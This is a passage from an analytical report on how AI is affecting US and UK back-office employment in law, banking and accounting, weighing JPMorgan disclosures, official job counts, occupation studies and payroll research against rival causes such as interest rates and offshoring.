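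The bank doesn't attribute the fall in operations staff to AI either. In JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), Barnum says managers had been told to stop treating hiring as the default answer to every problem. He describes this as a change of culture, not a hiring freeze, but it would reduce operations staff even without new tools. Of the six productivity measures on the slide, only the improvement of more than 10% for programmers is attributed to AI.

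### Four hours a week that do not reach the accounts

In the question session at the same event, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, described how AI had freed staff time without saving cash. According to JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), 150,000 employees use the bank's own language-model platform every week and think it saves them four hours a week. (Dimon said "a day", which the bank corrected in the transcript.) He said the bank doesn't count these hours when it calculates the return on AI projects, because the benefit is too vague, and doesn't see them in lower staff numbers.

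If the employees are right, they free 600,000 hours a week, equivalent to 15,000 full-time jobs or nearly 5% of the bank's 319,000 employees. The bank's total staff did not change. At $40 an hour over 48 weeks, the time is worth about $1.15 billion a year. The bank expected to spend about $105 billion in 2026, around $9 billion more than in 2025. Even if every freed hour became a cash saving, the total would offset only about an eighth of that increase, and an outsider who looked only at total costs could easily miss it.

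The bank does not plan to take the whole gain as lower costs. Its chief operating officer, Piepszak (2026), writes in *Letter to Shareholders* that it will reinvest freed capacity in growth, and that having fewer staff is not the goal but will probably be the result in some jobs. The bank expects to spend about $19.8 billion on technology in 2026, up 10%. Barnum said it had found about $600 million in efficiencies, some related to AI, which let it invest more than it otherwise could.

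Running the models may also become a noticeable cost. The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs* reports Barnum's view in July that this cost would stay trivial through 2026 but was about to grow quickly. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026) reports that the bank has also begun advising staff to think twice about their AI use, which suggests that it does not assume every use is worth its price.

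### Dimon's remarks in July

On JPMorgan Chase's July 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked whether banks could make cuts similar to those at Block, a payments company that had cut 40% of its workforce and credited AI tools. Dimon replied that AI would bring huge efficiency in parts of the company. He said the bank had already reduced jobs by 30% or 40% in "discrete areas" and had offered most of those people jobs elsewhere (JPMorgan Chase, 2026).

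The Next Web's headline changes this to 30% to 40% of jobs in some divisions, which sounds much larger. Dimon did not name the areas or give their size. If ten teams of 100 people each shrank by 40%, the bank would lose 400 posts, or about 0.1% of its staff. He was answering a question about AI, so it is reasonable to think that AI played a part, but he also said in that answer that the bank had been automating for 25 years with older technology. The next day, *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs* (Revell, 2026) reported that the bank reskills and redeploys workers as technology advances, instead of cutting headcount. Both accounts can be true if some teams shrink a lot while the bank's total headcount stays level.

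Dimon was less optimistic about profit. Another analyst asked when AI would slow the growth of costs, and he said this might happen in 2027 or 2028. But he also said "you don't uniquely benefit from AI", because every bank will use it to serve customers better and the gain will go to customers. If banks could keep such savings, he argued, their margins would be 80% after 20 years of computerisation. He expects smaller banks to get the same tools from banking software suppliers. In February he had given the example of share trades, which once took five days and cost 25 cents each, and now take seconds and cost less than a penny.

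Dimon's argument is a good reason to doubt any forecast that adds AI's whole saving to a bank's profit, but it doesn't show that banks keep none of it. A bank that adopts a tool two years before its rivals may keep the saving for those two years, and a large bank can spread the cost of building the tool over more customers. Dimon conceded that a bank might get ahead for a time. He also has reasons to lower investors' expectations and to tell the public that customers will benefit. If he is right, fees should be lower or interest rates on savings higher than they would otherwise have been, but his bank has not published figures that would show this.

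In law, prices have so far gone the other way. The largest firms raised their rates by about 9% in the same year that midsize firms gained work. The difference is probably that anyone can compare the price of a share trade, but it is much harder to judge whether a cheaper law firm would handle a large merger equally well.

JPMorgan's recent profits are weak evidence for or against a gain from AI, because a small back-office saving would be invisible among much larger changes. Net income for the second quarter of 2026 was about $21 billion, including a large gain on the bank's shares in Visa. Excluding one-off items, revenue and costs both rose 15% from a year earlier. Revenue from trading shares rose 86%. Fortune (2026) reported that Dimon told analysts conditions were "getting close to as good as it gets".

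### What executives report

Surveys of executives cover many more companies, though in less detail. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI. More than 80% reported that it had no effect on either their employment or their productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

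These answers can be consistent with the trials. Suppose a tool cuts the time a task takes by 26%, as in the default-judgment trial. If that task makes up 10% of a firm's work and half the staff who do it use the tool, the firm saves 1.3% of its working hours. Few executives could detect a change that small among everything else that affects their business, and many would reasonably report no effect. So would executives at firms where staff spent the saved time on other work.

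So the survey is good evidence that large gains across whole firms were rare, but much weaker evidence that there were no gains at all. It covers a period when most firms were using chatbots and agents could not yet do much office work on their own. The executives' forecasts are guesses about tools that have since changed. The survey also covers all industries, and back-office departments in law and finance may have gained more than the average firm because they have more of the work that AI does well.

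### What outsiders cannot verify

Companies choose which productivity figures to publish. JPMorgan runs about 6,000 software applications and nearly 1,000 uses of AI, and its slide shows six measures, all of which improved. Others may have got worse. The bank also gave the slides to the US securities regulator as "furnished" rather than "filed" material, so they carry less legal liability than the figures in its annual report.

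Ratios per employee leave out work done by outside suppliers. JPMorgan's footnotes define its staff measure as full-time employees. If 1,000 of them looked after a million accounts and the bank passed the work of 57 to an outside supplier, accounts per employee would rise by 6%, although nobody worked any faster. There is no evidence that the bank did this, but it would not show in the published figure. The same problem arises if a company moves people from operations to technology, or changes which jobs it counts as client-facing.

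The staffing percentages come without headcounts for each category, so people outside the bank can't work out how many operations jobs disappeared. They also can't tell how many people left by choice, how many took the jobs they were offered elsewhere, or what those jobs paid. Accounts per employee doesn't measure quality, so an operations team that answers fewer complaints, or answers them badly, could look more productive for a year or two.

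Estimates of the money gained from AI are even harder to check. JPMorgan counts as AI benefits the extra revenue, lower costs and savings from reduced risk that it considers directly attributable to AI, and revenue is the largest of the three. To estimate that revenue, the bank has to judge what customers would have bought without AI. It may do this carefully, using test groups that didn't get the new service, but investors see only the result. Cost savings depend less on such guesses, and a reader can at least ask which budget fell.

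A company could settle the question by publishing a before-and-after comparison for one process, such as payment exceptions, with contractors' hours and error rates included. An outsider could then separate the effect of faster work from the effects of outsourcing, growth and limits on hiring, and check whether the company's costs or its customers' fees had fallen.

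## Counting jobs in the occupations concerned

Companies rarely publish how many clerks or paralegals they employ, so most of the evidence on job numbers comes from official surveys. In the United States, the number of bookkeeping clerks and bank tellers is falling, while the number of lawyers and, on the latest count, paralegals is rising. Bookkeeping employment has fallen much faster than official forecasters expected. The counts alone don't establish whether AI is the cause, and they are less precise than they look.

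### Three surveys

The employer survey of occupations, which supplied the table in the first section, covers about 1.1 million workplaces. Employers report the jobs from their payrolls, according to the economist Gad Levanon, who used the survey for an analysis published in August 2026. The survey is large enough to split an occupation by industry, but it leaves out the self-employed. Its figures for an occupation within an industry also pool three years of data, so a sudden change shows up late. If employment held steady for two years and then fell by 9%, a simple three-year average would fall by only 3%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the survey, cautions against using it to compare years.

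The monthly payroll survey is much quicker, but it counts jobs by industry. *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* (Mehta, 2026) points out that the survey's figure for law covers the "legal services" industry. That includes a law firm's receptionists and excludes a paralegal who works for a bank. About 74% of paralegals work in legal services, so the industry count is at least relevant to them. Industry counts are nearly useless for bookkeepers, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts only 14% of them in the sector that includes accounting firms, with 8% in construction, 7% in retail and the rest spread across other industries.

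Household surveys, which collect people's own descriptions of their work, include the self-employed and people who have no job. But they sample few people in any one occupation, and workers don't always describe their jobs as their employers do. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* gives 1,172,268 clerks in 2024, a figure that appears to come from a household survey. The employer survey had 1,455,770, about a quarter more, even though it leaves out the self-employed. For paralegals, the employer survey had the lower count, 367,220, against 471,684 in Data USA's *Paralegals & legal assistants*. Probably some bookkeepers call themselves accountants or office managers, and some legal secretaries call themselves legal assistants. So these counts, like the two official ones in the first section, can't be compared with each other to measure growth.

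Official unemployment rates also come from a household survey. In the first quarter of 2026, the rate was 1.0% for lawyers and 3.6% for paralegals, according to Robert Half's *Data reveals which legal roles are in highest demand*. The national rate was 4.3% in May. These figures are mildly reassuring, but they count people as unemployed only if they are still looking for work. A paralegal who gives up looking, or takes a job in a shop, no longer counts as an unemployed paralegal.

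### Latest counts and projections

| Occupation | US employees, May 2025 | Official projection |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1,449,500 | +5.5% by 2035 (all business and financial occupations) |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,373,680 | −6% by 2035 |
| Lawyers | 747,750 (May 2024) | +5% by 2035 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 392,880 | +0.2% by 2034 |
| Tellers | 329,480 | −13% by 2035 |
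| Loan interviewers and clerks | 164,790 | Decline by 2035 |
| Legal secretaries and administrative assistants | 156,280 | −5.8% by 2034 |
| New accounts clerks | 36,860 | Decline by 2035 |
| Brokerage clerks | 35,940 | Decline by 2035 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. It expects legal occupations to grow 2.9% and office and administrative support to shrink 4.0%, a loss of 752,100 jobs. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that loss and the agency's explanation that automation and AI will probably reduce demand. The projection for lawyers comes from The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026), and those for bank clerks come from O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*. The projection for legal secretaries comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology,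 and employment, 2024–34* (2026), which lists AI as a reason for weak demand.

The agency has said it builds the effects of AI into its projections "conservatively" (Bureau of Labor Statistics). The last year's results suggest it may have been too conservative about clerical work. The next table compares one year's measured change with the change the agency had projected for a whole decade.

| Occupation | Change in one year, 2024–25 | Change projected for 2024–34 |
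|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −130,180 | −153,700 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | −82,090 | −94,300 |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | −31,030 | −30,800 |
| Tellers | −8,200 | −44,900 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +25,660 | +600 |

The number of bookkeeping clerk jobs fell 5.6% in a year, which is 87% of the loss expected over ten years. The agency has since moved the starting point of its projection to 2025 and projected a further fall of 85,600 jobs over the following decade. At the latest year's rate, a fall of that size would take about a year.

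It probably won't be that fast, because the survey's year-to-year changes are noisy, as the paralegal row shows best. Singulariki's *Legal occupations*, which republishes official data, gives 367,220 paralegals in May 2024, so the count rose 7% in a year. Demand for paralegals may really have grown that much, but the sample may also have changed, or employers may have retitled legal secretaries as paralegals. The 5.6% fall for bookkeepers calls for the same caution.

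The wider count, which adds the self-employed, also shows a fall in bookkeeping jobs, from 1,613,400 in 2024, according to Singulariki, to 1,532,400 in 2025, a drop of 5.0%. This is only weak confirmation, because the agency builds the wider count partly from the employer survey. Teller jobs, also taken from the wider count, fell more steadily, from 364,100 in 2022, according to CareerExplorer, to 347,400 in 2024, according to New Bearings, and 339,200 in 2025. That is a loss of about 8,300 a year, nearly twice the pace in the official projection.

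### The 18 occupations flagged for AI

In November 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics identified 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that it thought AI could reasonably be expected to affect. Employment in them fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*. Medical secretary jobs, which are growing with the healthcare industry, offset much of the decline in the others. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell 1.6%, the same as the year before.

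The 1.6% decline cannot be applied directly to law and finance, because most of it was in customer service, which is call-centre rather than back-office work. The 17 occupations have roughly 9 million jobs, so the decline is about 145,000 jobs, and customer service representatives account for 130,180 of them, or about 90%. The other 16 occupations barely shrank as a group, because growth in some offset losses in others. The most relevant occupation on the list, credit authorizers, checkers and clerks, has shrunk by 26.2% since May 2022, more than any of the others, but it has only around 11,000 jobs.

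The agency described its list as examples and warned against treating it as "exhaustive or definitive". The latest count for these occupations is from May 2025, because the employer survey comes out once a year. The next release, in 2027, will be the first to cover the spread of agents during 2026.

### The legal sector's record

The monthly figures for the legal industry are more current and more positive. The industry had a record 1,237,200 jobs in May 2026, 7.6% more than five years earlier, according to a Reuters report in TaxProf Blog's *Law Jobs*. It added 5,100 jobs in June, the largest monthly gain in more than two years (TaxProf Blog's *Continued Growth in Legal Sector* (2026)). It added about 2,000 in September, the sixth monthly rise in a row (Law360's *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth*), and another 2,400 in October, reaching a new record (Law360's *US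 Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*). Adding the June, September and October gains to the May figure gives about 1,246,700, so the October total was probably at least that, unless the agency has revised the earlier months down.

Revisions are often larger than the changes that make headlines. *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records. Will the Surge Continue?* (Brown, 2026) gave the first count of legal-sector jobs for December 2025 as 1,208,100. A month later, *US Legal Sector Leads Nationwide Job Growth as Law Firms Expand* (The Law Reporters, 2026) reported a gain of 5,500 jobs in January, to 1,236,600, which implies that December's count had been revised to 1,231,100. That revision added 23,000 jobs, more than the 20,800 gained in the whole year to April 2026. May's "record" was also slightly lower than the 1,237,600 first reported for February in *Jobs in legal sector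 continue to grow, reaching historical high* (ABA Journal). The direction is clear over several years, but a revision could easily erase a single month's gain of 1,200 or 2,400.

The record employment figure also doesn't show the mix of jobs. A law firm that hires ten lawyers and lets eight secretaries go adds two jobs to the industry's total. Brown cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which headcount at US firms grew nearly 3% in 2025. That growth is consistent with strong demand for lawyers but doesn't show what happened to support staff. Legal employment is also not growing unusually fast by historical standards. Its previous peak was just under 1.18 million jobs in May 2007, and it took nearly 15 years to return to that level.

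The count of legal jobs is good evidence that AI had not caused a general loss of jobs in law by October 2026, but much weaker evidence that legal back-office workers are safe.

### Levanon's comparison of occupations

Levanon tried to separate what is happening to an occupation from what is happening to the industries that employ it. If retailers cut their total staff by 3% and their clerks by 4%, only about one percentage point of the clerks' loss is specific to clerks. If hospitals add 2% to their total staff and cut clerks by 2%, the clerks have fallen four points behind. He estimated this specific part for each occupation across all its industries at once, in four steps:

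1. He took the change in employment for every combination of occupation and broad industry in the employer survey, and dropped combinations with fewer than 50 workers.
2. He ran a regression that split each change into a part shared by the whole industry and a part shared by the whole occupation, giving more weight to larger combinations.
3. He set the average of the occupation parts to zero. A result of −3 therefore means that the occupation grew three percentage points a year more slowly than the average job, after allowing for its industries.
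4. He did this for 2015–19 and again for 2023–25. He left out the pandemic years, and he chose periods that did not straddle a 2018 change in the official job definitions.

| Occupation or group | 2015–19, % a year | 2023–25, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Supervisors of office staff | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Secretaries | −2.5 | +0.9 |
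| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Operations managers | +4.7 | +5.5 |

Bookkeeping clerks also turned from growth to decline on this measure. This reversal is the most interesting result, because clerical work has been shrinking for about forty years and a continued slow decline would have been expected. The figures are relative to other jobs, though, so an occupation that "grew" in 2015–19 did not necessarily add many workers.

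Levanon estimates that office and administrative jobs fell 4.8% a year after adjusting for industry, and 5.0% before. Because the two figures are close, he concludes that clerical jobs are not shrinking just because they are in shrinking industries. That seems right, but the size of the fall is hard to reconcile with his other results. Office and administrative work has about 18.8 million jobs. General office clerks (2.5 million) barely changed, secretaries (about 3.4 million) grew, and customer service representatives (2.9 million) fell 4.2%. For the whole group to fall 4.8% a year, the remaining 10 million or so jobs would have to be falling by about 8% a year, faster than bookkeeping jobs did in their bad year. Possibly 4.8% is the total over two years, which would make the annual fall about 2.4%, still a sharp decline.

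His rules also exclude many of the workers in this field. He includes an occupation only if its effective number of industries is at least two. That number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of the occupation's workers in each industry, so an occupation spread evenly over four industries scores four. Some 96% of tellers work in banks, credit unions and similar lenders, so they score about 1.1. Paralegals, with 74% in legal services and 13% in government, score about 1.8 at most. The analysis therefore cannot include tellers and probably doesn't include paralegals either. Overall, it covers about 46% of employment.

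### Codifiability and the forecast for paralegals

Levanon compared his results with two of the exposure rankings that the Bureau of Labor Statistics now combines in its AI exposure categories. Neither ranking seems to have predicted which jobs would shrink. If exposure led to job losses, its correlation with employment growth should have been negative, but across 29 groups of white-collar occupations it was +0.28 for one ranking and +0.05 for the other. With only 29 groups, even +0.28 could easily be chance. Employment of managers and lawyers, who scored as highly exposed, kept growing.

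He proposes a different predictor, codifiability. A job is codifiable if an employer can write down exactly what the output should be and check that it is right, without relying much on a person's judgement or accountability. The prediction depends on how much of the job remains once software does the tasks it can. Most of a records clerk's job would be gone, while a manager who lost the same share of tasks would still have to make decisions, persuade people and answer for the results.

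Some comparisons between neighbouring jobs support this idea. Computer programmers, who write code to someone else's specification, declined, while software developers, who design the software, grew about 2% a year. Translators also declined. Their work is skilled, but a client can specify and evaluate a translation fairly easily. Other cases fit the idea less well. Secretaries, for example, did better than before. Levanon's explanation is that earlier technology had already removed the codifiable part of their work, but he admits that he arrived at this after seeing the result. He also judges how codifiable each job is from a description of it rather than from a score fixed in advance, so it would be easy to call a job codifiable because it shrank.

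The idea fits bookkeeping fairly well, since software can match most lines in a reconciliation and the totals show whether it succeeded. But in the accounting tests in earlier sections, the strongest agents' remaining mistakes were mostly errors of judgement, which a reviewer can find only by going back to the source documents. If output is hard to check, the job is less codifiable than it looks, and some bookkeepers will stay to check it. Official forecasters also expect bookkeeping clerks to spend more time analysing accounts and advising clients.

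Levanon expects each new release of the employer survey to show a deeper clerical decline, with the weakness spreading to procedural professional work and putting pressure on jobs such as paralegals. He also expects the number of claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators to start shrinking within two or three years. He gives no date or size for the effect on paralegals, so that part of the forecast is hard to prove wrong, and the 7% rise in the latest count gives it little support. However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has moved in his direction, cutting its projected growth for paralegals from 1.2% for the decade to 2033 to 0.2% for the decade to 2034.

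He acknowledges several limitations. His method finds only a correlation, and offshoring, cheaper labour, new regulation or a change of job title could also make an occupation shrink within its industries. It cannot show that the change began when generative AI arrived. The 2023–25 data include little from 2025 and nothing from 2026. The survey leaves out freelancers, so a translator who leaves a company to freelance appears as a lost job. The figures are also net changes, so new jobs created by the technology hide some of the losses.

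Levanon argues that most of these limits make his estimates a lower bound. This is reasonable for the effect of all technology if technology caused the decline. But offshoring and relabelling inflate the estimates, as would a correction after companies hired too many office staff in 2020–22, so the estimates are not a lower bound for the effect of AI.

### Paralegals and bank tellers after earlier automation

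People who doubt that AI will reduce employment often cite two older cases. One is document review in large lawsuits, where classifiers took over part of the work in the 2010s and paralegals did not disappear. The latest count of paralegals is 392,880. The legal industry had 1,127,600 jobs in November 2015, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal sector adds 600 jobs in November*, and nearly 10% more by May 2026.

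This is a counterexample to the claim that automating a legal task must reduce legal employment, but it is a weaker guide to the effects of language models. The classifiers could do little of a paralegal's job beyond sorting documents, whereas current agents also attempt research, drafting and filing. Much of the document review had also already moved to contract staff, so many of the people whose reading the software replaced may never have been counted as paralegals.

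The bank-teller case has a longer record, and it did not end well for tellers. Cash machines took over the most routine part of the job, but tellers' employment grew while banks were opening branches. An invented bank shows how both can happen:

- It begins with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each, or 2,000 tellers.
- Cash machines let each branch manage with 14 tellers, which would cut the total to 1,400.
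- Branches are now cheaper to run, so the bank opens 45 more. With 145 branches, it employs 2,030 tellers, slightly more than at the start.
- Customers move to online banking, and the bank closes 19% of its branches. About 117 remain, with roughly 1,640 tellers.

The number of US bank branches fell 19% between 2014 and 2024, according to a Federal Reserve study cited in eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* (2026). That is about 2.1% a year, close to the 2.3% annual fall in teller numbers between 2022 and 2025. The periods differ, but the similar rates suggest that closures account for most of the recent decline in tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* attributes the closures to online tools such as mobile cheque deposits, and predicts that video kiosks and more capable cash machines will also reduce the number of tellers in each remaining branch.

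The first technology made tellers' work cheaper but still left customers a reason to visit, which the later one removed. The case shows that automating tasks can leave employment intact for a long time, but only while demand for the rest of the job grows quickly enough. Cheaper bookkeeping could likewise lead small businesses to buy more of it, but the current fall in bookkeepers' employment suggests that, so far, they haven't bought enough more to make up for the time saved.

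### Vacancies in London

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner and often consists of job advertisements. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Led Job Losses Bite for London’s Coders, Lawyers and Analysts* (June 2026) reported that a search for "finance analyst" on one prominent recruitment website found around 80 vacancies in London, compared with more than 350 four years earlier, a fall of at least 77%.

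Vacancies are a poor measure of jobs, though, because they depend on how many people a firm wants to hire, not how many it employs. A bank with 1,000 analysts, of whom 100 leave every year, has to advertise 100 jobs a year to stay the same size. If it decides to shrink by 7.7%, it advertises only 23, so vacancies fall 77% while 923 analysts remain. The London figure also comes from a single website, which employers may use less than they did, and 2022 was a strong year for hiring. The figure is decent evidence that new analysts now find it harder to get in, but it cannot show how many analysts London has lost.

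## Separating the effect of AI from other causes of job change

US employment of bookkeeping clerks and tellers is falling, but AI is only one possible cause. To isolate its effect, some researchers compare occupations that are highly exposed to AI with occupations that are not, and others compare firms or workers that use AI with those that don't. The occupation comparisons suggest that employers are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, while the comparisons of firms or workers mostly find no job losses where AI is in use. These findings conflict less than they seem to, but neither kind of study has yet precisely measured the effect on bookkeepers, paralegals or bank clerks separately.

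### The rival causes

| Cause | How it could reduce back-office jobs | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Fewer loans and property sales leave less paperwork | Jobs fall most in lending and recover when rates fall |
| Over-hiring in 2020–22 | Firms hired more staff than they needed, then stopped replacing leavers | The decline stops once employment is back at its old level |
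| Moving work abroad | Staff in another country do the same work | Jobs rise at the foreign office or supplier |
| Older software | Bank feeds, invoice matching and online banking remove tasks | The decline began before late 2022 and also occurs at firms without language models |

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the hiring boom was ending at about the same time. A simple comparison of employment before and after ChatGPT's release would attribute all of the change to AI, including any caused by higher interest rates or the end of the hiring boom.

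The effect of moving work abroad is also hard to separate from the effect of AI, because both suit codifiable work such as processing invoices. If an American insurer moves 100 invoice clerks' jobs to Manila, US employment falls by 100 in an occupation that AI exposure rankings put near the top, even though no language model was involved.

Older software raises the same problem, as the bank tellers show. Levanon found that bookkeeping switched from growth to decline after 2019, which is evidence against a simple continuation of the long decline in clerical work. But small firms often adopt software years after large ones do, so older software can still cause a decline that begins long after its release.

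### Comparing occupations by exposure

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and, within each age band, compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

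The study finds no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since November 2022 has fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10% in the other three. That leaves young workers' employment in the most exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025, so it is still widening. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

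The 19% is a gap between more and less exposed jobs, so it doesn't measure the share of young workers who lost a job. Part of the gap is growth in the less exposed jobs, and some of that growth may come from people who would otherwise have worked in the exposed ones. Suppose 200 young workers are split evenly between exposed and unexposed jobs, and then ten of them end up in warehouses instead of offices. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, although everyone is employed. Many young workers seem to have shifted in this way, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only about 2%.

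The gap comes from a hiring slowdown rather than displacement. After 2022, hiring rates for young workers in the most and least exposed jobs diverged. Separations, meaning departures for any reason, fell in both groups, and by at least as much in the most exposed jobs. Because separations include both resignations and dismissals, a larger fall in resignations could hide a small rise in dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

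Pay moved much less than employment. Starting pay for young workers shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI, although the data cover only base salary, not bonuses.

The decline also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude, with each use classified as automation, where the user hands over the task, or as help with a task the user does. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. Occupations where AI mostly helps the user showed no such decline.

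### Accounting, clerical and legal jobs in the payroll data

| Exposure group | Legal and financial occupations in it |
|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | Accountants, bookkeeping clerks, billing clerks, tellers, loan officers, compliance officers, paralegals, legal secretaries |
| Second most exposed fifth | Lawyers, financial analysts, financial managers, treasurers and controllers |

Nearly all the back-office occupations are therefore in the group where young workers' employment has done worst, though each occupation may not have followed the group's trend. The paper has no separate employment series for any of these jobs, but the researchers publish occupation-level results every month on a public website. The most exposed group also includes chief executives, customer service representatives and software developers. Ranked by employment in the payroll data, accountants are fourth in the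 group, but bookkeeping clerks are 23rd, tellers 26th, paralegals 31st and legal secretaries 41st. Paralegal employment could therefore rise or fall without much effect on the group's average.

The paper lists accountants and auditors as examples of occupations with the most automated use of Claude, which is associated with falling employment among young workers. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because some of those conversations probably come from shop owners who do their own books and would not have hired an accountant anyway.

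The best evidence for law firms, accounting firms and banks comes from comparing payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped industries into five sectors, one of which covers professional, information and financial services. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in that sector's jobs most exposed to AI fell 6% in the payroll data and 8% in the survey. In its least exposed jobs, it grew 17% and 13%. The gap was similar in both sources, at 23 percentage points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey, although the survey's margin of error puts its gap anywhere from 7 to 35 points.

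The gap overstates what happened to clerks, because the least exposed jobs in any sector, such as cleaning and moving stock, are a poor guide to how many bookkeepers a firm would otherwise have hired. The 6% to 8% fall is the more useful measure.

Across the whole economy, the survey shows a gap of only 2 points, which could be zero, while the payroll data show a gap of 13 points for the same years. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. A young person looking for a bookkeeping job at a hospital may therefore face a very different market from one applying to an accounting firm. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the disagreement. The payroll sample has few firms with under ten employees, so it provides little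 evidence about small businesses that employ one bookkeeper.

### How well the payroll study rules out other causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early, descriptive indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. They do test several rival explanations by adjusting for other characteristics of each occupation. The next table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed group, using a smaller set of firms that they could follow from 2018.

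| Adjusted for | Gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference. The evidence for this is fairly strong for the economy as a whole, where the jobs most sensitive to rates are in industries such as construction that have little exposure to AI. It is weaker for lending, because the measure of rate sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may therefore miss the effect of the 2022 rate rises on clerks at mortgage lenders.

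Over-hiring during the pandemic seems to explain only part of the fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs. Their employment in these jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs during the pandemic, and has fallen about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, returning the gap to its 2018–19 level by November 2022. If over-hiring were the only cause, the decline should have stopped then, but it has continued for more than three years.

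A more careful version of the over-hiring explanation is that firms that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 still employ them as 28-year-olds and don't need new ones. If so, jobs exposed to AI should now have unusually many workers aged 26 to 30. Instead, employment in that age group is about 5 points lower in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, though the difference is not statistically significant.

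A general hiring slump is harder to rule out as an explanation, because any such slump shrinks the youngest age band fastest. Suppose people enter an occupation at 22, 25 new workers start every year, and nobody leaves before 26. The band from 22 to 25 then holds 100 people. If employers cut recruitment by a fifth, that band shrinks to 80 within four years, while the older bands barely change at first. Jobs that people enter at 18 would show less of this effect in the 22-to-25 band, and they are more often the jobs less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

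Their evidence on moving work abroad is indirect. Work that can be done from home is usually also easier to send overseas, so they looked separately at jobs that can't be done from home. Young workers also did worse in the more AI-exposed of those jobs. But the classification they use counts bookkeeping clerks as unable to work from home, and firms have outsourced bookkeeping for years, so this test doesn't settle much for bookkeepers.

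Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. A 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler of online career profiles and job adverts found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a nearly identical analysis on payroll data, AI exposure still predicted the fall and remote work did not. The difference in results probably comes from the data.

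Of the three controls, education matters most. It halves the gap, and with all three controls the remaining 8 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Perhaps something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and the harm is being mistaken for an effect of AI. Or perhaps AI is best at the knowledge people learn in formal education, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range, which seems reasonable.

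The first interpretation is less convincing for clerks. Among occupations where at most 30% of workers have a degree, which probably include most clerical ones, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs while it grew in the least exposed. This gap extends to workers as old as 30.

They also compared exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same firm, which removes anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as a bad year. In this comparison, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 7% lower in the most exposed group and about 11% lower in the second most exposed. If AI were the main cause, the most exposed group would be expected to have the larger fall. The estimate for that group also changes with the sample rules and data. Under the sample rules of the paper's 2025 version, it was a fall of about 11%, but with the same rules and improved data the fall is about 5% and no longer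 statistically significant.

None of these tests separates the effect of language models from that of older software. A program that matches invoices to orders helps with many of the same tasks as a language model, so a study based only on exposure can't show whether a clerk's work went to a language model or to an ordinary accounting package.

### Danish workers who use chatbots and those who don't

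Comparing adopters with non-adopters avoids some of these problems. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, legal professionals, financial advisors and office clerks. About 25,000 of the 115,000 workers invited in late 2024 replied, from 7,000 workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

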